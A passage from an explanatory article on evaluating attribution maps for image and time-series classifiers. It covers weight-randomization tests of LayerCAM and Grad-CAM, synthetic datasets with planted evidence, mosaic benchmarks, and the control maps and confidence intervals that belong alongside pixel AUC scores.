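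The same brain-scan study shows that a map can localize fairly well without depending much on the classifier's decision. LayerCAM placed its highest value inside the tumour in 30.7% of images, the best result among the eight existing methods. After Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized only the final classification layer, LayerCAM's maps had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM's.

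They conclude that LayerCAM's maps depend mostly on the structure of the image. That may go too far, because the earlier layers still had their trained weights, and the correlation fell to 0.55 when they randomized some of those layers too. But a map that barely changes when the classification layer is random cannot explain why the network predicted one type of tumour rather than another.

### Images with planted evidence

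Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a dataset in which they know where the evidence is. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background does not reveal the class, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have been using the shapes.

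The *xaitimesynth* package does the same for time series by adding a class-dependent pattern to a background signal. Both approaches assume that an accurate model probably relies on the planted evidence if the input contains no other information about the class.

The assumption fails if the data contain an accidental clue. Suppose one class has 3 added to 30 of its 100 time points, while in the other class 30 points alternate between +3 and −3. Subtracting each series's mean then lowers the 70 background points by 0.9 in the first class and leaves them unchanged in the second, so a model could identify the class from the background alone. The example dataset in the *xaitimesynth* paper adds a pulse to one class and an oscillation to the other, so it would have this flaw if its series are standardized separately.

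Planted evidence can also spread beyond its mask. Kuturin and colleagues checked which pixels the editing tools had changed. For one image generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area was outside the requested region, compared with 1.1% and 0.2% for two others. A detector might correctly respond to the changed pixels outside the region.

If the dataset has no such flaws, any attribution on the background is an error, which we can't assume for most real photographs. But the model may use only part of the planted region. For example, one corner might be enough to recognize a triangle. A correct map of that corner would have a low pixel AUC, like the earlier map of one fifth of a dog, but a high relevance mass accuracy.

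Mosaics are a compromise between synthetic and real images. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two of the target class and two of other classes. Evidence for the class should lie in the two target photographs. Their backgrounds count as part of the target, so a map that highlights the grass around a cow is not penalized.

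Mosaics also remove two of the biases in pixel AUC. The target always covers half of the image, and a map whose values decrease with distance from the centre scores exactly 0.5, because all four quarters contain the same set of distances. But mosaics cannot show whether a map highlights the right part of a photograph. Scoring them also assumes that the classes do not share evidence, which is doubtful for some of the pairs Fresz and colleagues use, such as two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog.

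### What to report with the score

A study that reports pixel AUC should include the scores of several control maps on the same images:

- **A random map** checks the scoring code. Its average should be 0.5, and a different value suggests a problem such as incorrect handling of ties or empty masks.
- **A centre map** shows how much of the score could come from objects being in the middle.
- **Maps from other images** show how much comes from the usual position of objects, wherever that is, together with any bias in the attribution method. If a method scores 0.84 with the correct maps and 0.81 with maps from other images, only 0.03 of the score depends on matching the map to the image.

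An edge map is also a useful control for gradient methods, which can highlight edges whatever the model has learned. In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, the edge map's highest value was inside the edited region in 65% of the photographs, more than for any method that gave a usable map for all 200. The centre map had the highest average precision of the controls, so testing only one control could have given a misleading result.

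The comparison should use the difference between the method's score and the strongest control's score on each image, with a confidence interval for the average difference. If the interval comes from a bootstrap, related images should be resampled together. The full set of 368 edited photographs in the same study came from 217 scenes, and resampling whole scenes widened the intervals by 5% to 64%.

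Researchers who test a map by randomizing the model's weights should report the pixel AUC before and after, as well as the correlation between the two maps. Maps that highlight opposite halves of an object have a low correlation but can have the same AUC. If the AUC hardly falls when the whole network is randomized, the trained model contributes little to the score. Researchers should also state which layers they randomized, since LayerCAM's result on the brain scans depended heavily on this.

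Reporting results separately by object size also matters when comparing a map with controls. Kuturin and colleagues found that their region ensemble beat the centre map on the 58 photographs with small edits (average precision of 0.336 against 0.290) but lost to it on the eight with the largest edits (0.743 against 0.925). Results should also be reported separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because a map that highlights an object the model missed does not explain a correct recognition.
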